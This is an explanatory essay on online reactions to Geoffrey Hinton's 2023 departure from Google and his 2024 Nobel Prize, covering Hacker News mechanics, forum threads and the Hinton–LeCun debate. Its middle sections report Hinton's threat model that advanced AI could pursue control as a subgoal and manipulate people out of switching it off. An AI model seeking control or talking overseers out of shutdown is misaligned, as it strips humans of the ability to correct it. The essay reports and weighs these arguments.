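# How Hacker News reacted to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings about AI

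## Hinton's departure from Google and how Hacker News works

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research underlies modern neural networks, the brain-inspired programs that learn from examples and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, aged 75, he left Google after a decade there and began to speak freely about the dangers of AI. These include existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from humans. Hacker News (HN) is a link-sharing and discussion site run by the startup investor Y Combinator and read largely by programmers. Its users argued about Hinton in May 2023, again when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, and again after a Financial Times interview in September 2025.

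Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh (Prakash, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) credits him with popularising backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. He became a professor at the University of Toronto, and in 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company he founded with two students. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

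LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when Hinton left Google. He thinks Hinton's fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, so HN commenters could cite an eminent expert on either side.

### The events of 1 May 2023

The news broke on Monday 1 May, when the New York Times published an interview with Hinton by Cade Metz. Hinton had left the week before, according to Korn's CNN report, *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s ‘dangers’*. He told the Times that AI would fill the internet with convincing fakes until people would "not be able to know what is true anymore", and that it might take away more than just tedious jobs. He saw no easy way to keep "bad actors" from misusing it. He also said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

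Hinton's most widely repeated remark was about his own part in developing AI. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He was defending himself, but calling the defence an excuse also conceded that the work was not harmless. He also told the Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a notice from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, kept the words "part of him". Other outlets dropped them, so people who came to the story through a headline saw a more repentant Hinton than the one in the interview. The headline of Prakash's article says that he regrets his life's work, and the opening of the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* says more or less the same.

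Hinton himself corrected a different point the same day. In a tweet that Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces in full, he objected that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". The two motives are easy to confuse, but criticising AI in general creates trouble for an employer that sells it, and resigning removes that problem whether or not the employee has any complaint about the firm.

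He also gave the BBC a more ordinary reason: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He added that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that they would be more credible if he no longer worked there. These reasons are consistent with the tweet, but they make the resignation look less like a pure protest than some of the coverage suggested.

Hinton was less clear about what should be done about the dangers. He told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term. "I don't think we should stop developing this stuff," he said, and he warned that China would take a big lead if the United States stopped. He had not signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for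 six months. His statements are compatible if he meant that development should continue but the largest systems should be held back. Hinton did not explain how they fit together, and described himself as an expert on the science, not on policy.

Second-hand reports made his position even less clear. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) attributes the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to Hinton, but Korn's report attributes it to the open letter he had declined to sign.

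### How a thread forms

Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, started Hacker News (HN) in February 2007. Y Combinator still owns and funds the site, and its FAQ describes the team that runs it as editorially independent. A user submits a link with a title, normally the original headline. Other users can upvote it, and each upvote adds to its score, which HN calls points. Users cannot downvote stories. Every submission has a comments page, and the link and its comments make up a thread.

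The basic formula for ranking stories on Hacker News's front page divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it, so older stories sink. If the power were two, for example, a story with 16 points after two hours would have a value of 16 ÷ 2², or 4, and a ten-hour-old story would need 400 points to match it. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis of the algorithm, calls this exponent *gravity*. At that time, the software recalculated a story's rank mainly when someone upvoted it. Otherwise, it updated only one of the top 50 stories, chosen at random, every 30 seconds, so a story that had stopped getting votes could stay too high for many minutes.

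The FAQ says a story's rank is also affected by user flags, anti-abuse software, weightings for particular accounts and sites, moderators' decisions, and software that demotes "overheated discussions". *A List of Hacker News's Undocumented Features and Behaviors* (minimaxir, 2018), an unofficial guide by the user Max Woolf, gives the rule of thumb that this last demotion happens when a story has more comments than points. Moderators can overrule it. A quarrel over a subject like AI risk can therefore show how much readers care but also push the thread out of sight, so that it gets fewer votes.

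Comments form a tree, in which some reply to the story and others reply to comments. HN ranks comments by the same kind of formula as stories, so votes and recency both count. An early comment that gets many upvotes can dominate a page, because its replies appear beneath it and push everything else further down. Users with enough karma (roughly, the upvotes on their posts and comments minus the downvotes) can also downvote comments, and a comment with a net negative vote fades to grey.

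Moderators and users also remove a good deal. The best-known moderator is Dan Gackle, who posts as dang. Comments that users flag heavily, or that moderators or software kill, are hidden unless a reader has changed a setting to see them. Under the site's guidelines, commenters should respond to the strongest plausible reading of what someone wrote, and should not sneer, call names, or question whether another commenter has read the article. The last rule is somewhat relevant to the discussion of Hinton, because the New York Times and the Financial Times both charge for access. HN allows links to paywalled articles if a workaround exists, but a commenter can easily react to the title alone, and the guidelines discourage others from pointing it out.

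Big news brings many submissions of the same story. If a story has already had significant attention within about a year, HN buries later copies as duplicates, and moderators often move the comments from one thread into another. In October 2025 dang merged a follow-up post into the thread that had prompted it, explaining that separate posts split the discussion. The surviving thread isn't always the busiest, because moderators like to reward whoever submitted a story first. In one case they moved the comments from a ten-hour-old thread with many votes into an earlier submission with far fewer, then reset the earlier submission's timestamp to give it a full run on the front page.

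A merged thread can therefore mislead later readers. Its score may leave out votes that went to a duplicate, its date may be off by hours, and some of its comments may respond to a different article. HN also closes threads to new comments after two weeks, so a thread from May 2023 records only early reactions, and commenters cannot return to it to say that events have proved them right or wrong.

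### What votes can and cannot show

Readers can see how many points a story has, but according to minimaxir, only the author of a comment can see its score, a rule meant to prevent bandwagons. Whether readers can see comment scores matters more for judging opinion, but neither the FAQ nor the guidelines covers it. Hacker News's documentation for programmers who want its data defines a score for stories and poll options, and its sample comment has none.

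Comment scores were visible until 2011, when Graham hid them to prevent exchanges in which people literally tried to score points off one another. He then asked users what they thought in *Poll* (pg, 2011), posted under his username. Showing the scores won by 2,376 votes to 1,772, about 57 percent, but they stayed hidden. Some users in that discussion complained that long threads were now harder to read. One suggested that the order of the comments was a fair substitute, and another replied that their own comments had sometimes ranked above newer ones with more points.

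Hacker News gives an outsider little evidence of what its readers as a whole think of Hinton. A story's points measure interest in the link, and readers who find Hinton's warning absurd may upvote it as well as those who find it urgent, because both want to see it discussed. The number of comments measures activity, and a few people arguing with one another can produce a lot of it. A comment's position roughly reflects its support, but it also depends on the comment's age and on adjustments that outsiders can't see. Grey text is the clearest sign, but it shows only that downvotes outnumbered upvotes, and people downvote for rudeness as well as for error. None of these measures reflects the views of readers who never vote or comment.

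A thread can also look scornful after one hour and sympathetic after six without anyone having changed their mind. Objections are the quickest comments to write, so early comments on a provocative article tend to be hostile. Other readers, dismayed by the hostility, then write longer defences of the article, which often get more votes.

Regular readers' impressions of the site aren't reliable either. In a comment from 2026, dang described HN as "a statistical cloud" in which people notice the posts they dislike and give them more weight, so that opposing camps each become certain the site is biased against them. He thinks HN suffers more from this than other large sites because everyone reads the same threads and keeps running into views they dislike. Defending the site is part of his job, but he has also read far more of it than almost anyone. A user called johnfn disagreed, saying that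 hostility about AI was different in kind because critics of AI had attacked johnfn's ability as an engineer, which critics of the programming language TypeScript had never done. dang replied that more people feel more intensely about AI than about TypeScript, which would account for the difference.

A thread shows only which arguments particular people made and which of those drew replies. Whether a factual claim in a comment is true doesn't depend on how many people liked it.

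### Opinions of AI tools and opinions of AI risk

Researchers have tried to measure HN's mood about AI more systematically. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,195 HN stories from May 2022 to May 2024 and the 4,476 comments that replied to them directly. Each story linked to a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had an AI keyword such as "chatgpt" or "llm" in its title.

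Two of the researchers first labelled 385 stories and 385 comments by hand as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement on the comments, after allowing for chance, was 0.626 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent but means they still often read the same comment differently. The team then tested four language models against the hand labels and chose the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to label the whole collection. It scored 0.763 on comments by the F1 measure, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

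Neutral was the most common label, and positive comments outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues chart these shares over time but give no overall percentages, so the size of the positive lead is hard to determine. They also compared the AI stories with 22,455 stories about other GitHub projects and found a difference in the mix of comment sentiment that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.95 × 10⁻¹⁰). The test does not measure how large that difference is.

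This doesn't show what HN thought of Hinton's warnings, because the collection contains only links to code and could not have included a newspaper interview with him. At least 19 percent of the people who posted the stories had worked on the projects themselves, and commenters were often replying to someone who had just shown them their work. In one enthusiastic comment in the paper, a user thanks the maker of a browser extension that summarises articles: "Great job, I was doing it manually before!" The comment doesn't show whether that user worries about superintelligence.

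The two attitudes don't always go together. A programmer may use a chatbot every day and still fear what its successors will do, while another may find the same chatbot useless and conclude that talk of human extinction is marketing. Hinton expected AI to do more good than harm in the near term but thought it might escape human control, so a sentiment classifier could have labelled him positive or negative depending on which of his sentences it was given. The study also left out replies to other comments, which is where people argue, and its data stop in May 2024, before the Nobel Prize and well before the quarrels that johnfn complained about.

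## May 2023: his motives, his change of mind and LeCun's dissent

### How Hinton changed his mind

For most of his career, Hinton did not expect to see a machine as intelligent as a person. He once thought neural networks might take a century to come to fruition, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. By the time chatbots arrived, he had lowered his estimate to 30 to 50 years or more, as he told the New York Times. He then revised it, telling MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views," as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

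Hinton changed his mind over a few months. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* dates the change to the release of large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, which learn from text to predict what comes next. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, particularly impressed him.

He explained his reasoning on 3 May at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference. Brown gives a detailed account of the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But models like GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a brain and, he said, hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. If that is even roughly right, their training method may store knowledge more efficiently than the brain does.

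Digital networks can also share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, which are the strengths of its connections. A company can run identical copies on different machines, give each copy different data, work out how each should adjust its numbers, and apply the combined adjustment to all of them. Every copy then learns from all the data. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so they have to rely on language. Hinton called teaching someone quantum mechanics "a long, painful process".

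The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. Engineers had trained copies of networks in parallel for years before GPT-4, so this kind of sharing was not new in 2023, but by then a system was good enough to convince Hinton that it mattered. The chatbots of that time also shared knowledge only during training, and did not pass on what one user told them to the next. And a model trained on more text than anyone could read may know more than any person even if it learns less from each page. One of the comparisons in Brown's account comes close to this point. A doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss, but because of greater experience, not necessarily a better brain.

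Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 "eclipses a person" in general knowledge but is not as good at reasoning (Fortune, 2023). He did not think AI had already overtaken people, but he was worried because it could already do simple reasoning and was improving quickly.

Knowledge alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, so Hinton's argument also depends on what the machine would do. He pointed to subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system sets itself on the way to an aim someone has given it. A program told to organise a conference, for instance, would have to make finding a hall one of its aims. Hinton expected that such systems would soon find that control is "a very good subgoal", because it helps with almost any other aim. Even without malice or a survival instinct, which he agreed AI lacks, a system could seek control if it pursued its aims competently and nobody had found a way to make it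 respect limits.

Hinton argued that people could not count on switching off systems much smarter than themselves, or on keeping them away from anything important, because the systems would talk people out of it. They would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, he said, and even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". This is the most speculative step in his argument. Reading about manipulation does not necessarily make a system good at it, and in Brown's account Hinton relied on how much the models had read and cited no test of how well they persuade.

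He was also unsure how things would turn out. He said at the conference that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. But in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he says people may manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, then adds, "But maybe not." He advised young researchers to compare the number of people improving AI with the number trying to keep it under control, and to ask where they could make the most difference.

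The talk also helps clarify whether Hinton wanted development to stop. He had told the BBC that he did not, but according to AI Business, he said at EmTech that for anyone who takes existential risk seriously, "it might be quite sensible to just stop". Brown reports that Hinton considered it naive to expect this, because Google has to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China, and because medicine and other fields stand to gain. He seems to have thought that stopping might be wise if everyone did it, but that not everyone would. His one hopeful point was that an AI takeover would be equally bad for all countries, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

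### How readers explained his departure

HN's May 2023 threads on the departure and its 2023 and 2024 threads about LeCun were not accessible, so the comments from those years come from other sites, mainly Slashdot, an older technology news site with a similar readership. Slashdot's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'Godfather of AI', Leaves Google and Warns of Danger* drew 123 comments. The story quoted the New York Times at length and kept the words "a part of him", which some headlines had dropped. The post that opened the discussion on LessWrong, *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, did the same. Many members of that forum had worried about existential risk for years.

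Slashdot's commenters were much more interested in the dangers of AI than in Hinton. An early comment asked what dangers people could imagine, and many of the replies were about fake news, dependence on machines and the politics of chatbots. When one commenter claimed that ChatGPT would not answer questions about fascism, someone replied with the long answer it had just given. Other branches of the discussion moved on to communism and Donald Trump.

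Unlike HN, Slashdot shows each comment's score, up to a maximum of 5. One commenter wrote that people can commit atrocities with their bare hands, and that "Clippy 2.0", a reference to the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, would not be the worst of anyone's problems. A reply argued that AI makes attacks less risky for the attacker, as drones do compared with wartime bombers. Both comments scored 4, so both arguments had support, but we can't tell from the scores which had more, because only some users can award points at any time and the scale stops at 5.

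The discussion came closest to Hinton's argument when someone asked how a program that only generates text could hurt anybody. One reply pointed to AutoGPT, a program from that spring that makes a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out. The commenter imagined somebody telling it to hack into nuclear weapons, and noted that it would not understand why it should stop. Another commenter observed that whenever people think they will be safe as long as nobody does X, "the code to do X is normally already available on GitHub". At EmTech, Hinton similarly feared that someone would sooner or later give AI the ability to set subgoals, and noted that some versions of the technology already had it. But the Slashdot scenario requires a person with a terrible goal, while Hinton's worry also covers ordinary goals.

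Only a few commenters tried to explain Hinton himself. One asked whether another was calling him a Luddite, and a different commenter dismissed the whole alarm as "a new Luddite movement". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The label fits Hinton badly, because he had spent fifty years building the technology, expected it to help medicine and, according to AI Business, said he would not have quit over job losses alone.

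Hinton himself attributed his change of mind to new evidence, but some readers found its speed suspicious. "What a difference a month makes!" begins a post in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a discussion on a small forum called Scanalyst. The post contrasts his May warnings with a CBS interview the forum had shared in early April, in which it describes him as largely dismissive. But he had not been entirely reassuring in March. When CBS asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." On the day the news of his departure broke, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. His worry clearly predated his resignation, and the dates fit the release of the new models.

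Hinton's remark about regret naturally reads as guilt, and Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, presented him as having "serious second thoughts about the fruits of his labors". A commenter on TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023) cited the *Jurassic Park* line about scientists who were so busy finding out whether they could do something that they never asked whether they should. This criticism is a bit unfair to Hinton, who for decades expected the results to arrive after his death, but it is fairer for his last years at Google, when progress was fast and other researchers were already raising the alarm. Guilt could explain why he felt he had to speak, but not why he came to think that machines would soon be smarter than people.

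The case for age and retirement is stronger than much of the coverage implied. Korn notes that Hinton had worked at Google only part-time. He also felt too old for technical work, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, and he later said that he had always planned to retire at 75. More than two years after he left, Fortune wrote that he had "cleared the air" about his reasons in an interview. If he had always meant to leave at 75, it is odd to say that he would not have quit over job losses, since he would have left anyway. Perhaps he left because of his age, and his fears determined exactly when he left and what he did next. He may also have had several reasons and explained them differently to different audiences.

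His tweet supports a fourth explanation, **freedom from an employer**, as does the contrast between March and May. While he still worked for Google he stopped at "That's all I'll say", and within days of leaving he was describing humanity as a possible passing phase. A change of mind would also explain this contrast, however. The HeraldNet opinion column *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner* turns the employer explanation into a criticism by arguing that his concerns would have been more effective several years earlier, when researchers without a retirement to fall back on were voicing them. The complaint is reasonable if Hinton already shared their concerns and kept quiet, but by his own account he did not yet believe that the largest danger was close.

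Some critics elsewhere thought Hinton only wanted publicity. He certainly sought attention, giving several major interviews in a week, but a public warning needs attention. The correction he tweeted counts against their view, because it made his departure less dramatic. He could have let people believe he had quit to denounce Google, but he made clear that he had left on good terms.

None of these motives would affect the strength of his argument about subgoals. They matter mostly to people who can't assess the argument and have to decide how far to trust him. Those people also had to decide how far to trust Yann LeCun, who disagreed with him.

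### LeCun's case against existential risk

LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, and the two are friends. Commenters who cite LeCun often conflate the two parts of his argument.

The better-known part of LeCun's dissent is about what current systems lack. In Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, an October 2024 story that drew 87 comments, he says that a house cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and that today's best AI has none of these. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling machines much smarter than people, LeCun replied that people would first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a cat. He also argues that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, which will take entirely new methods, according to a summary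 of his views in Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk.

Hinton disagreed about the facts, since he thought GPT-4 could already do simple reasoning. But even if LeCun is right about LLMs, he has shown only that the danger is not close. Someone could accept the cat comparison and still think that a later kind of AI will be dangerous, and that it would be wise to prepare before anyone has a design. LeCun answers that preparing without a design is guesswork, much as engineers could not have made jet airliners safe before anyone had built a jet engine. But his answer depends on there being enough time between the first design and the first dangerous system.

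The other part of LeCun's case would apply however capable AI became. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton summarises it as the view that people will always control these systems because they build them. This is the central disagreement between them. LeCun treats control as a matter of design, like the brakes on a car. Hinton says that people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves and have "no idea how to deal with it". He adds that anyone who claims to know exactly what will happen is talking nonsense. That criticism would apply to confident predictions of doom as well as to LeCun's view.

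### What follows when the experts disagree

In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, which Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton's view was closer to Bengio's. That spring LeCun had told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he didn't think either Hinton or Bengio gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. Even a close colleague could misjudge what Hinton believed or was about to say, so it isn't surprising that strangers on the internet did too.

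Disagreement among experts is not a reason to ignore the risk. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at zero and another at 10 percent (an invented figure, since Hinton declined to give CBS one). A reader who trusts them equally should end up at about 5 percent, which would still be an enormous risk. To get back to nearly zero, the reader needs a reason to think that LeCun is much more likely to be right, and that reason has to come from the arguments rather than the prize. Bengio makes a similar point in the Slashdot story, where he responds that he hopes LeCun is right but doesn't think that hope is enough.

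The same reasoning limits what Hinton's supporters can claim. Two laureates against one is too small a sample to show what the field thinks, and the three have worked together and influenced one another for decades, so their views are not independent. They won their award for making neural networks work, which is good evidence that they understand the technology but weaker evidence that they can predict how soon it will improve or whether people will control it. Hinton made a well-known failed forecast about radiologists, and LeCun's record is also mixed. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*, a profile updated in February 2026, credits him with good long-term intuitions about how to design networks but finds that he has repeatedly underestimated what LLMs would soon be able to do. The cat comparison depends on this second kind of judgement.

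LeCun's position had not softened by then. According to the profile, he estimated the extinction risk at about 0 percent and opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He had left Meta in November 2025 to found the company AMI Labs.

A Hacker News thread about LeCun in early 2026 drew 41 points and 8 comments. The user songodongo made fun of his confidence, quoting him as saying "you certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do". D-Machine agreed that the quotations were embarrassing but thought he was right that LLMs are "a dead end". alyxya couldn't understand the hostility to LLMs when they kept improving, and suspected that the critics had not seriously tried them. alyxya had also been a sceptic but, like Hinton, had switched sides after seeing what the models could do.

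D-Machine and alyxya may not disagree. LLMs could keep improving for years, as they have so far, and still need some further idea to reach what LeCun has in mind. None of the three comments mentions extinction, and calling LLMs a dead end doesn't settle whether AI could cause it. LeCun doesn't think AI itself is a dead end, and at AMI Labs he is trying to build systems that have a model of the physical world and can plan. If he succeeds, the comparison with a cat will no longer reassure anyone, and his case will depend entirely on whether people can control what he has built.

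## October 2024: the Nobel Prize thread and his remarks on risk

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University, for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The user drpossum submitted the news to HN. A copy of the thread on another site lists 943 points and 145 comments, but the comment count seems to include only direct replies to the link. With nested replies, the total is about 770.

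The score doesn't show that readers approved of the award. One commenter, drpossum, wondered whether it was a "travesty" and said they would have considered declining it out of respect for the field. dang replaced the original link, a short summary, with the academy's longer scientific background paper, so commenters weren't all reacting to the same document.

### Whether the work counts as physics

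The first fifth of the thread is mostly about whether the work is physics, and the question recurs later. The fullest case against the award came from mishaevtikhiev, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics and had spent four years in deep learning. They wrote that it "makes zero sense" as a physics prize and that the academy's announcement stretched the connection. A friend of theirs joked that the committee now considers anything physicists do after leaving academia, and might honour cryptocurrency next. Several commenters had suggested that physics had stalled and left nobody better to reward. mishaevtikhiev replied that the prize often comes decades after the work, so the academy had a backlog to choose from, including the atomic force microscope.

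Other physicists agreed. sega_sai was sure Hinton deserved some sort of prize but found a physics prize "really bizarre". elashri argued that if being useful to physicists were enough, Stephen Wolfram should win for Mathematica, a mathematics program physicists use much more.

On the other side, nabla9 pointed out that Hinton's Boltzmann machine is mathematically a model of a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet, with an external field added. The academy similarly wrote that the two winners "used tools from physics", in a press release quoted in Brown University's *2024 Nobel Prize in Physics Awarded* (2024). robotresearcher called Hinton's inventions a contribution to physics, not in physics, because large experiments depend on them. dguest gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists have long used neural networks to identify one type of particle, cutting false signals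 about tenfold.

radioactivist, a statistical physicist, accepted nabla9's facts but drew a sharp line between work that physics inspired and work that is physics. So they disagreed mainly about what the word covers. Precedent favours a broad reading: jhbadger noted that the 1912 prize went to Gustaf Dalén for a better light for lighthouses and buoys. But Dalén's light was at least a physical device, and Hinton's invention is an algorithm.

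When the academy called, Hinton's first reaction was "I don't do physics", as he recalls in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He put the odds of a psychologist like himself winning at one in two million and concluded that he was probably dreaming.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Some commenters doubted that the work had mattered. hxnamer had never heard that Hopfield's networks or Boltzmann machines had been very important in the history of the field. legel replied that restricted Boltzmann machines had been "a huge revolution" and linked to a paper Hinton published in *Science* in 2006.

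Hinton and Terry Sejnowski, a student of Hopfield's, developed the original Boltzmann machine in the 1980s. The University of Toronto reported that Hinton explained in his Nobel lecture that it grew out of Hopfield's networks. The machine is a network of units that are either on or off. Each pattern of on and off units has an energy, E, which is lower when strongly connected units are on together. Patterns with lower energy are more likely, with probability proportional to e^(−E). Physicists use the same formula for the molecules of a gas.

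If two units have a connection of strength 1, E is −1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The chance that both are on is e ÷ (e + 3), or about 48 percent, compared with 25 percent without the connection. To train the network, a program adjusts the connections until the patterns the network produces resemble the data.

In the restricted version, the units form two layers, one for the data and one "hidden", and connections run only between the layers. Once the data are fixed, the program can work out each hidden unit separately, which makes training much faster. Hinton did not invent this version. dr_dshiv credited it to Paul Smolensky, who had called it the Harmonium, and another commenter traced Smolensky's account to a 1986 book.

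In 2006, Hinton used these machines to train deep networks, and chriskanan and etiam explained in drpossum's thread why that mattered. Until then, backpropagation rarely worked on networks with more than two layers, partly because the corrections shrank as they passed back from layer to layer. If each layer passed on a quarter of the correction, only about a thousandth would be left after five layers. Hinton trained one restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, used its hidden layer as the data for a second, and so on. The stack gave the deep network sensible starting connections, which backpropagation could then fine-tune for a particular task.

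Within a few years researchers found simpler remedies, such as better random starting values, and dropped the Boltzmann stage. lr1970 was therefore roughly right that nobody uses the method in practice any more. versteegen objected that it had stayed useful for modelling images, and that the 2006 paper had more than 23,000 citations. chriskanan thought that deep learning might never have taken off without it, since almost everyone in AI then opposed neural networks. Nobody can test that, but it explains why Hinton's standing among researchers doesn't depend on whether his method survived, because he showed that deep networks could work when most of his colleagues had given up on them.

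### What the commenters made of his warnings

Only about 8 to 13 of the roughly 770 comments (1 to 2 percent) bear on Hinton's warnings, depending on how strictly one counts. Including every comment about harm from AI raises the total to about 25, or 3 percent. A single branch about Barack Obama's Peace Prize and the wars that followed it has more comments than that.

The main exchange began with ChrisArchitect, who had been listening to a live radio interview with Hinton. Hinton was in a small hotel room in California. When the conversation turned to what the prize was for, he "started to go off on AI concerns", and the interview ended soon afterwards. scarmig hoped Hinton would speak "a lot of truth to power". hackernewds thought an obsession might be taking over, "or perhaps guilt in Oppenheimer fashion", a reference to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first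 atomic bombs. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) made the same comparison two days later.

Neither diagnosis fits well with what Hinton said elsewhere. In a telephone interview recorded just after he heard the news, published in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), the interviewer, not Hinton, brought up his fears. As for guilt, he told a press conference in Stockholm that December that he did not regret his work. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, according to Deschamps (2024), though he wished he had thought of safety sooner. He had sounded more regretful in the New York Times in May 2023.

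CamperBob2 doubted that Hinton would have got the prize "if he hadn't turned to alarmism in his dotage". The academy keeps its nominations secret for 50 years, so nobody outside it can check this yet, but its published reasons are scientific and its remarks about society differ from his. It wrote, in a passage that henrikschroder quoted, that the future use of neural networks "depends on how we humans choose to use" them, whereas Hinton's greatest fear is that people will lose that choice.

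chrsw offered a new explanation for his resignation in 2023, suggesting that the committee would never have honoured a Google employee and that Hinton had left partly for that reason. chipdart called this a conspiracy theory. Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that he had no idea anyone had even nominated him, and leaving a job in the hope of a physics prize would be an odd plan for someone who doesn't do physics.

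In another branch, FredPret argued that if Hinton was a socialist, he should give all his prize money to the government. Vecr replied that Hinton would need it for research on AI risk. Hinton gave half of his share to a Canadian organisation that trains people in indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He offered the other half to Sejnowski because they had agreed in the 1980s to split any Nobel that only one of them won. Sejnowski refused it, so they used it to set up a prize in his name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". chriskanan had been surprised that Sejnowski wasn't a third winner, and Hinton agreed that he easily could have been.

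The remaining comments about harm mostly concern what people do with AI. tgv called Hinton's work "a net negative for the world". Separo answered by listing benefits, including protein folding and disaster response, and tgv replied that researchers had been promising many of these for decades. In another branch, lhnmx wrote that people mainly use AI for military targeting, surveillance and manipulating opinion, and that more advanced AI would eliminate all knowledge jobs. Hinton worries about several of these harms too, but none of these comments discusses his argument that AI itself could take control.

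### What Hinton said from October to December

Hinton talked about that argument repeatedly after the award. In the October telephone interview, he compared AI with climate change, where he said everybody knows the remedy is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing. He had no such remedy for AI. He wanted governments to force big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that firms like OpenAI "can't just put safety research on the back burner".

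He was blunter about OpenAI at a virtual press conference that the University of Toronto held the same day. After thanking his mentors and students, he said he was "particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman", and then, as Fortune (2024) reports, that he had better leave it there. The student was Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped lead the board members who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The removal was brief, as ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* notes. Hinton's objection was presumably the one he had made on the telephone, that the company was neglecting safety. He also hoped that AI would bring "a better life for everybody", according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

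He gave a fuller account in Stockholm on 6 December, in the interview where he described the academy's call. He said the urgent risks come from people misusing AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks, make fake videos or design new viruses. He thought it "crazy" that companies were releasing the weights of large models, the numbers that store what a network has learned, because anyone can then retrain the model for another purpose.

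The longer-term risk is that AI becomes smarter than people and takes over. Hinton knew of only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and it took a lot of evolution to make that possible. He compared training an AI to raising a child, which depends less on rewards and punishments than on showing the child good behaviour. Developers were instead training chatbots on all the data they could get, including the diaries of serial killers. If the comparison holds, people have some hope of shaping what an AI wants, but no more of a guarantee than parents have about how a child will turn out. Hinton didn't claim to know what would happen, and called people crazy if they were sure either that everything would be fine or that AI would take over.

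At the Nobel banquet on 10 December, he put more of the blame on business, saying there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" create beings smarter than people, "our safety will not be the top priority". He named no company in the passage, which BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* quotes. In May 2023 he had made a point of saying that Google had acted very responsibly.

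Later that month he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. His previous figure was 10 percent, according to Macao News (2024). In Stockholm he gave even odds that AI would overtake people within about 5 to 20 years. If that makes the chance 80 percent over thirty years, and only such an AI could cause extinction, his estimate implies that people would survive its arrival at least three times out of four. Others tend to leave out the thirty-year limit when they repeat his estimate, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) does.

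### Whether the prize made a difference on HN

Searches turned up no HN thread about the Altman remark or the extinction estimate. The October thread closed to new comments well before the banquet, so it contains only predictions about the speech. The user seydor expected it to be "interesting", and ChrisArchitect thought it "might be something".

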